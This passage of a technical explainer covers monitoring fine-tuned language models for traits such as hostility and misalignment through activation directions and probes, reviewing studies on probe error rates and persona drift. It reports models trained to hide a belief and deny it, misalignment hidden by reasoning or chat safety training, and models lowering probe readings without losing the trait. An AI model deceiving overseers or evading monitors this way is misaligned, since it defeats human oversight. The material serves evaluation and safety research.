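| Extraversion, Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Neuroticism, Llama-3-8B | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

The activation-based score had the smallest spread for every trait, although for agreeableness in Qwen-2.5-7B its spread was only slightly smaller than that of the judged answers (0.68 versus 0.69). This supports the claim that the activation-based score is more stable in the small models tested.

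Repeatability doesn't show that the scores are right. On neuroticism, Llama-3-8B scores 12 when its answers are judged and 32 when the score is computed from its activations, and each method gives nearly the same result every time. If both are supposed to measure the same trait on the same scale, at least one of them is consistently wrong.

Write the score from prompt set $j$ as

$$m_j = \tau + b + e_j,$$

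where $\tau$ is the true level of the trait, $b$ is the method's constant error and $e_j$ is the part that changes with the wording. Repeating the test with new wordings reveals the spread of $e_j$ but nothing about $b$. A method that ignored the model and always returned 50 would have no spread at all. The paper itself limits its main claim to lower variance, and it acknowledges that the judge's preferences can affect the absolute scores.

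Stability still helps when the engineers compare two checkpoints, because less noise makes a small shift easier to detect. If $b$ is the same for both checkpoints, it also cancels when they subtract one score from the other. But the method has to respond when the trait changes, and testing one unchanged model ten times can't show that it does.

The engineers could test the direction by retraining last week's checkpoint three times, with none, a quarter and all of the rude transcripts, replacing those left out with the polite rewrites from the control fine-tune. People who don't know which checkpoint is which would then rate the replies for hostility. The direction passes if its readings rise along with those ratings. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* passed a simpler test of this kind, since a chatbot prompted to be highly sycophantic scored higher than one prompted for low sycophancy.

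## Whether a direction keeps its meaning across personas and model versions

A hostility direction that passes these tests on last week's checkpoint can still give misleading readings on this week's. The engineers can compare readings between checkpoints or conversations only if a reading of 2.0 means the same amount of hostility in each. Psychologists who compare questionnaire scores between groups of people call this requirement measurement invariance.

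### False shifts and hidden shifts

In the model with two-number activations, polite replies averaged $(1, 1)$, hostile ones averaged $(3, 1)$, and the hostility direction was $(1, 0)$. Let $t$ be how hostile a reply really is, from 0 at the polite average to 1 at the hostile one. The reading is then

$$r = \beta + \lambda t$$

with $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$. Last week's average reading of 1.2 therefore means that $t = 0.1$.

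Fine-tuning can change $\beta$ by moving all the activations, and it can change $\lambda$ by rotating the line from polite to hostile replies away from the old direction. The table shows what the engineers would see if they kept using the old direction, $(1, 0)$.

| New checkpoint | Polite average | Hostile average | True hostility $t$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.1 | 1.2 |
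| More hostile, same encoding | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| No more hostile, moved baseline | (1.8, 1) | (3.8, 1) | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| More hostile, rotated and moved | (0.6, 1) | (1.8, 2.6) | 0.5 | 1.2 |

In the third row, a model that is no ruder than before gets the same reading as one halfway to open hostility. In the last row, the line from polite to hostile has a cosine of 0.6 with the old direction, which reduces $\lambda$ to 1.2, and the baseline has fallen by 0.4. Because of these two changes, the reading shows none of a real shift.

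Subtracting two readings from the same checkpoint removes $\beta$ but not $\lambda$. Suppose an angry customer raises $t$ by 0.4 in both checkpoints. The reading rises by 0.8 in the old checkpoint and 0.48 in the rotated one, so the engineers would calculate an interaction of −0.32 between weights and context when there is none. Changing the context might also alter $\beta$ or $\lambda$ while the weights stay fixed.

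### The same trait under another persona

Researchers usually extract a trait direction from a model in its ordinary assistant persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) reports that when directions were extracted again after prompting the model to adopt a persona, the model encoded the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona. Directions that differed more also differed in how they steered behaviour and in how well they worked as probes. The abstract gives no figures, so it is evidence that the problem exists but not that it is large.

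If the problem is large, it will be worst in the conversations that most need monitoring. The engineers built and tested their direction on a model in its default persona, so their tests apply less as a conversation moves the model away from that persona. Lu and colleagues found that this can happen without anyone requesting a new persona. If $\lambda$ shrinks as the retailer's model drifts, its rudest replies could produce normal readings.

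Some probes carry over between personas. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B thousands of pairs of tasks and recorded which task the model chose. They used the choices to calculate a preference score for each task, then trained a probe to predict the score from the model's activation at the end of the task prompt. They trained it only on the default assistant, and in Gemma its predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the scores of new tasks.

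When Gemma was prompted to be evil, its preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.146. A probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should therefore have made predictions that correlated with the evil persona's preferences at about −0.146, but the actual correlation was +0.243. Probes were also trained on one of seven personas and tested on another. In all 42 pairings, the probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the test persona's preferences than the training persona's preferences did. But a correlation of 0.243 explains only about 6% of the variance, and the probes remained biased towards the persona they were trained on.

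Gilg and colleagues also had Gemma read finished answers to 500 harmful requests and to harmless requests on the same topics. On average, the harmful answers scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher for the evil persona. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model's representation of the same text, still scored the harmful answers lower for the evil persona, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain the reversal.

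The probe therefore still roughly measured what the current persona favours, but its relationship to harmlessness reversed. The assistant's readings alone could not have shown which of the two the probe tracked, because the assistant prefers harmless tasks. The retailer's direction could have the same flaw. If it actually tracks how far a reply departs from what the current character would normally say, it will detect insults from a polite assistant but miss them once rudeness has become normal for the model.

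### One misalignment direction or several

Soligo and colleagues (2025) claimed that models with emergent misalignment converge on a common direction, even when trained on different bad examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), who dispute the claim in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. A common direction would make monitoring easier, because engineers could extract it from one misaligned model and use it to check others with the same original weights.

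Li and colleagues suspected that the agreement came from the datasets' shared format, in which a user asks for advice and gets a bad answer. They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a wider range of data, including insecure code, unpopular aesthetic preferences and the advice rewritten as code. They then computed a difference-of-means direction for each misaligned model and compared the directions at every layer.

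| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

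The fifth row is the most informative because its two datasets contain the same bad medical advice and differ only in format. The cosine is still well below the 0.77 between medical and financial advice. The retailer's transcripts are laid out as tickets, so a direction computed from a model that learned rudeness in ordinary chat may be a poor measure of rudeness learned from those transcripts.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which normally gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code direction, as an engineer might do if they relied on a common direction, more than tripled the rate to 15.28%.

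That increase is odd, since the two directions were nearly at right angles and removing one should barely have affected the other. One possible explanation is that the medical model's readings on the insecure-code direction were usually negative. Removing a direction sets the reading along it to zero, which would have moved them towards the misaligned end. Li and colleagues didn't compare the result with removing a random direction, so the increase might also have little to do with insecure code. Either way, the insecure-code direction was no use for repairing this model.

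The low cosines don't rule out a shared component. Suppose one fine-tune shifts activations by $(1, 3, 0)$ and another by $(1, 0, 3)$, where the first coordinate is misalignment and the others are specific to each dataset. The cosine between the shifts is only 0.1, but both contain the same amount of misalignment. This could reconcile Li and colleagues' results with Wang and colleagues' toxic persona latent, which was active in GPT‑4o models trained on insecure code and in those trained on bad advice, because a sparse autoencoder can isolate one component of a shift that a difference of means would combine with the rest.

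Li and colleagues also question whether fine-tuning on insecure code resembles prompting a model to be evil, which matters because trait directions usually come from prompts. In four models, they used the original model's activations to measure how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts got more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.745 between distance and evilness. With an evil system prompt instead of fine-tuning, the average was −0.082, but the models varied widely, from −0.663 in Olmo, where the prompt produced almost the same pattern as fine-tuning, to +0.693 in Gemma. Nadaf's evidence for a shared route came from a model trained on bad advice, so it may not extend to code.

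### Shared attention heads

Models can also share the parts that produce a behaviour. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, each gathering its own information from earlier tokens and adding the result to the activation. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. They then looked for the heads responsible for misalignment in each copy.

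They computed a misalignment direction for each copy. Then they took one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model, put it into the original model, and measured how far this turned the activation at a later layer towards that direction. Of the 368 heads they tried, the same three were among the top five in every copy.

To check that these heads affect behaviour, they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs while the copy wrote its answers. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers left the rates at 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. When they swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between copies, the average effects on how strongly a model preferred misaligned answers ranged from 59% to 119% of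 the original.

This is fairly good evidence for shared parts, though the behavioural test used only nine prompts. The agreement between the head rankings may be somewhat inflated, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical copy. They didn't test insecure code, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions for advice datasets, so the two studies don't conflict.

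Even if an insecure-code model relied on the same three heads, its direction could still differ. A head adds $W_O z$ to the activation, where $z$ holds the information the head has gathered and $W_O$ is a weight matrix. In a simple case where $W_O$ leaves $z$ unchanged, $z = (1, 0)$ and $z = (0, 1)$ produce additions at right angles. Two fine-tunes can therefore use the same head but push the activation in unrelated directions. If the retailer's engineers found that both checkpoints used the same heads for rude replies, they would know where to intervene, but they still couldn't assume that the old direction gave comparable readings.

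### What stays stable through pretraining

A short fine-tuning run changes a model much less than pretraining, the long first stage of its training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tracked directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) across 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Early checkpoints can't follow a system prompt, so the researchers described a character called Alex, began a sentence about what he would do in some situation, and let the model continue it.

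The researchers could extract working trait directions after only 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, and the similarity rose steadily at later checkpoints. Despite this low similarity, the early directions steered the finished chat model towards their traits. Random directions and directions from shuffled labels had little effect at the checkpoints where they were tested.

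One exception was in a second model, Apertus-8B, where evil directions from before about 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version, although early impolite and sycophantic directions mostly still worked. A direction's meaning can also change. In OLMo, the evil continuations used for extraction became more sadistic as pretraining went on, and the sycophantic ones became less evasive.

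Steering can work with a less accurate direction than monitoring needs, so these results don't show that an old direction gives accurate readings. Moskvoretskii and colleagues mostly steered by adding a vector about half as long as a typical activation. If the old and new directions have a cosine of 0.3, adding that vector along the old direction still moves the activation along the new one by about 15% of a typical activation's length, which may be enough for steering. But if activations vary equally in all directions, readings along the two directions share only 9% of their variance, so a monitor using the old direction would miss most of what the new one measures.

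The cosine also depends on how the researchers obtained their examples. At the final OLMo checkpoint, they extracted evil directions from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. All three steered the model, and the story direction worked better on dialogues than the dialogue direction did, but the cosines between them were below 0.5. Changing the judge that filtered the examples mattered much less, and the resulting directions for the same trait had cosines of at least 0.93. So if the retailer's engineers change their extraction prompts between checkpoints, the direction can rotate a lot even if the model hasn't changed.

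### Curved persona space

Even within one checkpoint, a single direction may not represent a trait for every persona. If the activations of different personas lie on a curved surface, "more hostile" might be one direction for a support assistant and another for a pirate. In the same way, the straight line through space that points north from Oslo is about 60 degrees from the one that points north from Nairobi.

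Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, looked for such a surface in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They gave each model about 2,000 personas and asked each persona 40 questions. For each persona, they averaged the model's activations after subtracting the activations produced by a prompt without a persona. The resulting points varied in about 15 to 23 dimensions, far fewer than the thousands in an activation but many more than one.

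They then compared two measures of how far apart personas are: straight-line distance and geodesic distance, which follows a path through neighbouring personas and counts a step as longer if it goes in a direction in which nearby personas rarely vary. For each test, they took one persona, a second that behaved very similarly and a third that behaved very differently, and checked whether the second was closer to the first than the third was. In the Llama model, straight-line distance got this right 62.1% of the time and geodesic distance 68.2%. Geodesic distance was also more accurate in the other two models, by 5.1 and 5.5 percentage points.

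The geodesic method gained 11 to 12 points where the path between two personas was most bent, but only 1 to 1.5 where it was nearly straight. This supports a curved space, but curvature accounts for only part of the gain, since rescaling the dimensions while still measuring in straight lines raised Llama's score to 64.3%. Both methods also did poorly on the most bent paths, given that guessing would score 50%.

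Xu and colleagues measured distances between personas, not readings along a trait direction, so their results don't show how much error a straight hostility direction would introduce. The error may well be small for small changes around the default persona. It is a bigger concern if the model has adopted a very different character, and the ICML results suggest that probes also do worse in that case.

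### Choosing a direction for the new checkpoint

The retailer's engineers could keep last week's direction, extract a new one from this week's checkpoint, or use both. Keeping the old one holds the measurement fixed, but if the trait's encoding has changed, they can make either of the errors in the table at the start. Running both sets of replies through the old checkpoint avoids this problem but measures only the text.

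Extracting a new direction from the fine-tuned model accounts for any rotation in how the model represents the trait, but it can hide the shift researchers are trying to detect. Suppose fine-tuning makes replies curt even when the model is told to "be polite". On the old scale, the polite reference point moves from 0 to 0.4 and the model's ordinary replies move from 0.1 to 0.46, while the hostile reference point stays at 1. A new scale running from polite to hostile would still put the ordinary replies at 0.1, because $(0.46 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.1$, and so would not show the shift. The extraction may also fail, as it did when Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to be evil.

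Reporting both readings with the cosine between the directions gives a warning when the encoding has changed. The engineers first need to know how much the cosine varies by chance. They can split the extraction questions in half and extract a direction from each half, separately for each checkpoint. If the cosine between halves is 0.85 in both checkpoints, and a half-set direction from one checkpoint has a cosine of 0.83 with one from the other, then the estimated cosine without noise is

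$$\frac{0.83}{\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.85}} \approx 0.98.$$

A cosine near 1 between the two extracted directions would indicate almost no rotation. It wouldn't show whether the baseline had moved, because adding the same vector to every activation leaves a difference of means unchanged. It also wouldn't show that the direction tracks hostility, since both extractions may have picked up the same irrelevant feature.

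Behavioural calibration tests the meaning of the reading more directly. The engineers take the reading at the last prompt token for a varied set of customer messages, let each checkpoint reply, and have people rate the replies blind. They then fit a separate line for each checkpoint,

$$s = a + b\,r,$$

where $s$ is the average hostility rating and $r$ the reading. If the two lines roughly coincide, a given reading predicts the same behaviour in both. If a reading of 2.0 comes before hostile replies 10% of the time in the old checkpoint and 1% of the time in the new one, much of an apparent rise to 2.0 may be false.

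Li and colleagues' results suggest calibrating on reworded prompts as well. They paraphrased questions or added random tokens to them, which changed how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were. Readings along a standard misalignment direction had correlations with these changes of −0.06 to 0.69. The correlations were 0.33 to 0.75 for a direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' evilness scores on other prompts. However, they had to fit a new direction for each fine-tuned model, so the new checkpoint's readings would be along a different direction from last week's.

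Calibration needs enough hostile replies to fit a line, so if hostility is rare, the engineers may have to collect thousands of replies. They could ask the model to be rude instead, but the line might then hold only for requested rudeness. They also need to calibrate separately for refund disputes, abusive customers and any persona the company gives the model. If the reading rises before behaviour changes, there are no hostile replies to calibrate against, so the engineers can't use this method to tell an early warning from a moved baseline.

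## How strong the evidence from a reading is

The retailer's engineers want to know whether the weekend's fine-tune made their model more hostile. It may have caused no shift in hostility, a general shift that appears under a neutral prompt, or a conditional shift that doesn't. A trait reading will rarely show for certain which of these happened, but it can make some more probable than others. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the test would give the same result in each case.

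### The value of a positive or clean result

Suppose the engineers decide in advance how large a rise along the hostility direction counts as a positive result. The test's sensitivity is the share of real shifts that give a positive result, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless updates that do. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is with and without a shift:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{shift})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{no shift})}$$

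Multiplying the odds of a shift before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

In a hypothetical case, one update in ten causes a hostility shift, and the neutral-prompt test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds of a shift from 1:9 to 8:9, or a probability of about 47%. The probability stays below half because updates that cause no shift are nine times as common as those that do. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and lowers the probability from 10% to about 2.4%.

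That calculation assumes that every shift is general. Now suppose that half of the real shifts are conditional, and that the neutral test flags those only as often as it flags harmless updates. Out of 1,000 updates, the engineers would expect these results:

| | Positive | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| General shift | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Conditional shift | 5 | 45 | 50 |
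| All updates | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 135 positive results now come from real shifts, so the probability of a real shift after a positive result is about 33%. After a clean result, it is 55/865, or about 6.4%, and most of that is the probability of a conditional shift. The test can't distinguish a conditional shift from no shift, so a clean result barely changes that probability, from 5% to 5.2%.

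A second test on held-out staff transcripts would help more than further neutral prompts. If it flags 80% of each kind of shift and 10% of harmless updates, and its errors are independent of the first test's, a second clean result lowers the 6.4% to about 1.5%.

The starting probability matters as much as the test. In the first example, a starting probability of 50% instead of 10% would put the probability after a positive result at 89%. The retailer's engineers might reasonably start above 10% because customers have complained, but the manager's new instructions could also explain the complaints.

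### Published error rates

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) report the published test most like the retailer's. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, from four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. During fine-tuning, they ran each checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation at the last prompt token had moved along each direction. They fitted a statistical model to checkpoints from four training datasets to predict, from these seven measurements, how often a checkpoint would give misaligned answers to standard questions. The monitor flagged any checkpoint with a predicted rate above 6%.

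On 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, the seven-trait monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.0% and missed 1.8% of the 217 checkpoints that were above the threshold. A monitor based on a single "evil" direction had a false-positive rate of 8.4% and missed roughly 15% to 17%. With the retailer's 10% prior and the seven-trait monitor's error rates, a flagged checkpoint would have about an 85% chance of being above the threshold.

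The retailer can't simply use these rates. The 468 checkpoints came from 36 training runs, and 24 of those runs became misaligned, so only 12 stayed harmless throughout. If a test raises a false alarm on a share $p$ of harmless runs, the chance of no false alarms in $n$ independent harmless runs is $(1-p)^n$. Even if the test raised no false alarms on 12 runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) puts the minimum number of harmless cases at 29 to certify a rate of 10% and 59 to certify a rate of 5%.

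The published miss rate also leaves out conditional shifts. Nghiem and colleagues labelled a checkpoint safe if it gave few misaligned answers to the standard questions. They would have labelled a checkpoint that misbehaved only under a coding prompt as safe, and so counted a monitor that failed to flag it as correct.

Harmless fine-tuning moved the readings too. Two Llama runs had drifted equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Telling them apart required all seven readings. *CANARY* (2026) reports a more specific detector, which responded to training on harmful medical advice but gave no usable signal for a harmless legal persona or random tokens. These are the right sort of controls, but a detector that doesn't respond to harmless persona changes might also miss a small change in character, such as a model becoming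 a little curt.

Most other published rates are for probes that classify single replies or conversations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built five probes each for sycophancy and deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents that use tools. The table shows how much each probe detected at a strict threshold.

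| Probe | Test material | False-positive rate | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio | New examples on the training subjects | 1% | 86.2% |
| The same probe | Arithmetic | 1% | 20.0% |
| Deception, all five probes, Bajwa and Poesio | New kinds of scenario | 1% | 1.8% to 7.5% |
| Falsification, *AgentDecept* | Agent transcripts | 2% | 56.8% |
| The same probe | Agent transcripts | 1% | 18.9% |

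The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, and an operator has to choose one. A company that sends 10,000 replies a day would get about 100 false alarms daily at a 1% false positive rate, so it needs a strict threshold. At a strict threshold, a clean result is very weak evidence that the trait is absent. On arithmetic, the sycophancy probe detected 20% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 20, but a clean result has one of 0.81, which barely changes the odds.

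A threshold may also produce more false positives on new material than it was set to allow. In one agent test, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set a threshold for a false-positive rate of at most 10% and then measured 18.67% on the test data. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 0.2% of the time, so the harmless test cases probably differed from the ones used to set the threshold.

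Published detection rates can differ for the same probe design. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their deception probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code had set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this reduced the detection rate to 73.2%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a rate of 86.7% from another reproduction.

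The retailer needs to decide whether an ordinary commercial update has caused a shift in hostility or sycophancy, including one that appears only under certain conditions. There appears to be no published false-positive rate for this use. Calibration against behaviour appears just as scarce, since the fits in *Neural Transparency* compare readings with requested traits instead.

The engineers could estimate their own false-alarm rate by running the test on harmless fine-tunes, such as versions trained on different batches of polite transcripts. They would need at least 29 such fine-tunes, none of which triggered a false alarm, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 10%. Testing the same checkpoint against itself takes less work, but it measures only random noise, not the drift that harmless training causes.

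### What 800 clean replies can rule out

The same arithmetic limits what the engineers can learn from replies. Suppose they collect 800 and none is hostile. If the true rate is $p$ and the replies are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{800}$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/800} \approx 0.0037$$

The bound is therefore just under 0.4%. At 10,000 replies a day, the model could still insult 37 customers a day. If the judge misses a fifth of hostile replies, the bound rises to about 0.47%.

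A clean result also applies only to the prompts sampled. Dubiński and colleagues' 800 answers per model and system prompt came from only eight questions, so a clean result would be strong evidence about those questions but weak evidence about others. If the eight questions were a random sample of everything customers might ask, a model that is hostile on 31% of questions would still have about a 5% chance of giving clean answers to all eight ($0.69^8 \approx 0.05$), so the result couldn't rule out that rate.

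Rewording a question adds less evidence than asking a new one, because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats its 30 questions about a model's self-interest as the independent units, even though it words each one six ways. The retailer should spend its budget on more kinds of complaint before it collects more replies to each.

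### When readings and replies disagree

The engineers will have both readings and replies, and the two may point in different directions.

| Result | Rival explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading up, replies unchanged | An early warning; harmless drift; something in the context that suppresses the behaviour; too few replies | Compare with the control fine-tune, remove whatever might suppress the behaviour, and collect more replies |
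| Replies changed, reading flat | A direction that misses this kind of hostility; a changed encoding; a badly placed threshold; a mistaken judge | Check the raw readings, have people score the replies, and test the direction on the old checkpoint prompted to be rude in the same way |
| Both changed, in one context only | A conditional weight-level shift; a context that affects both checkpoints equally; chance, if there were many contexts | Run the old checkpoint in that context, then retest both with fresh questions and change one feature at a time |

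Kaplan found a clear case of the first result. He fine-tuned two models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and took internal readings with Nghiem and colleagues' code. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the readings and the misaligned answers rose together. In Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, the readings rose steadily with the share of harmful advice, but even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. Its answers changed noticeably only when the harmful share was 90%.

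Those readings reflected a change in the weights, though a tester could easily have dismissed them as harmless drift. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers of the same fine-tuned models got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Reasoning had kept the effect out of the answers, and a few hundred tokens were enough to hide most of it. Meaningless text in place of the reasoning appeared to hide about half as much, though Kaplan is less certain of that estimate, so the model wasn't just reconsidering its answer.

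The reasoning becomes part of the context for the final answer, so this was a weight-level shift that one kind of context suppressed. This result comes from only one small model, and not every unexplained rise will have the same explanation. OpenAI's toxic persona latent also rose before misaligned answers appeared, but those answers appeared when the share of bad data grew, not when the context changed. The retailer's engineers should first try removing the suppressing context, because that needs no further training. If the model reasons before replying, they should test it with reasoning on and off.

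Chat replies can also look normal because the model had safety training on chat-style prompts. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which this training made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. If the retailer's model can also issue refunds or close accounts, the engineers need to test those actions as well as its chat replies.

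Cooney and colleagues' results show how the second kind of disagreement can arise. They trained 13 models to hide a belief and checked for that belief in the models' written reasoning. One model had learned to assume that the user was female. It used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but only 0.52 on lies that came from training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest replies it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. But its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to give lies higher readings than honest replies. Someone who looked only at which replies crossed the threshold would have missed much of this difference.

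To test whether training caused the Goldowsky-Dill probe's poor performance, the researchers prompted ordinary models to keep the same gender secret. The probe did poorly on these too, so it seems to have trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. A second probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted models but had a median score of 0.65 on the trained ones, which suggests that fine-tuning made the lie harder for it to detect.

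The retailer's engineers can make the same comparison by prompting last week's checkpoint to be rude in the way the new one is, perhaps with the same sarcasm about refund policies. If the hostility direction misses that too, it doesn't cover this kind of rudeness. If it detects the prompted rudeness but not the new checkpoint's, the fine-tune has probably changed how the model encodes rudeness. Optimising a model against a probe can also make the probe's readings weaker evidence, because the model may learn to lower the reading without losing the trait.

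When a model's replies and its trait reading both change in one context, a reading averaged over the replies may add little evidence beyond the replies themselves, because ruder text raises the reading by itself. A reading taken at the last prompt token, or from both checkpoints on the same text, adds more.

### Several probes from the same data

The engineers might build three hostility probes to strengthen their case. If each has the invented error rates used earlier and all three give a positive result, multiplying the likelihood ratios would give $8^3 = 512$ and raise the 10% prior to 98%, provided the probes' errors are independent.

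Multiplying is valid only if the probes' errors are independent. Suppose instead that half of each probe's false alarms have a common cause, such as shorter replies, that sets off all three probes on 5% of harmless updates. Three unrelated false alarms almost never coincide, so the chance of three positives without a shift is about 5%. With a shift, it is 51% if the probes' misses are independent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, and the probability of a shift is 53%, only slightly above the 47% from a single probe.

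Probes built from the same examples are likely to share such causes. Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes differed in how they computed the direction and combined the tokens, but all learned from the same pairs of honest and deceptive prompts. On new examples of that kind, all five had AUROCs of at least 0.94. On role-played lies, their AUROCs fell to between 0.55 and 0.71. The researchers' sycophancy probes may share a different flaw, because the researchers didn't check how well any probe separated sycophantic agreement from agreement with a user who was right.

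Probes for different traits aren't necessarily independent either. Nghiem and colleagues' seven trait directions overlapped, and a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how fine-tuning moved the models along them. That axis remained dominant after the researchers corrected for the overlap, so fine-tuning did tend to move several traits together. Engineers who see harmlessness fall and power-seeking rise may therefore be counting one change twice.

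Testing many directions also makes it easy to report only the one that fits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of writing training text to implant false facts, using eight trait directions, each of which had separated held-out examples perfectly. One kind of text had higher readings for sycophancy, dishonesty and manipulativeness on all seven facts, but only the difference in sycophancy was statistically significant on every fact. The difference in dishonesty was significant on four facts and the difference in manipulativeness on three. The same text had lower readings for evil on three facts, and for callousness on three. Someone who looked at only one direction could have concluded that either kind of text was darker.

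Evidence corroborates a reading better if it has different weaknesses. The engineers could build a second direction from real complaints labelled by people instead of from prompted answers. They could also have other people rate the new checkpoint's replies without seeing the readings. An automatic judge is a weaker check if it also chose the answers used to build the direction, because anything it mistakes for hostility could affect both results.
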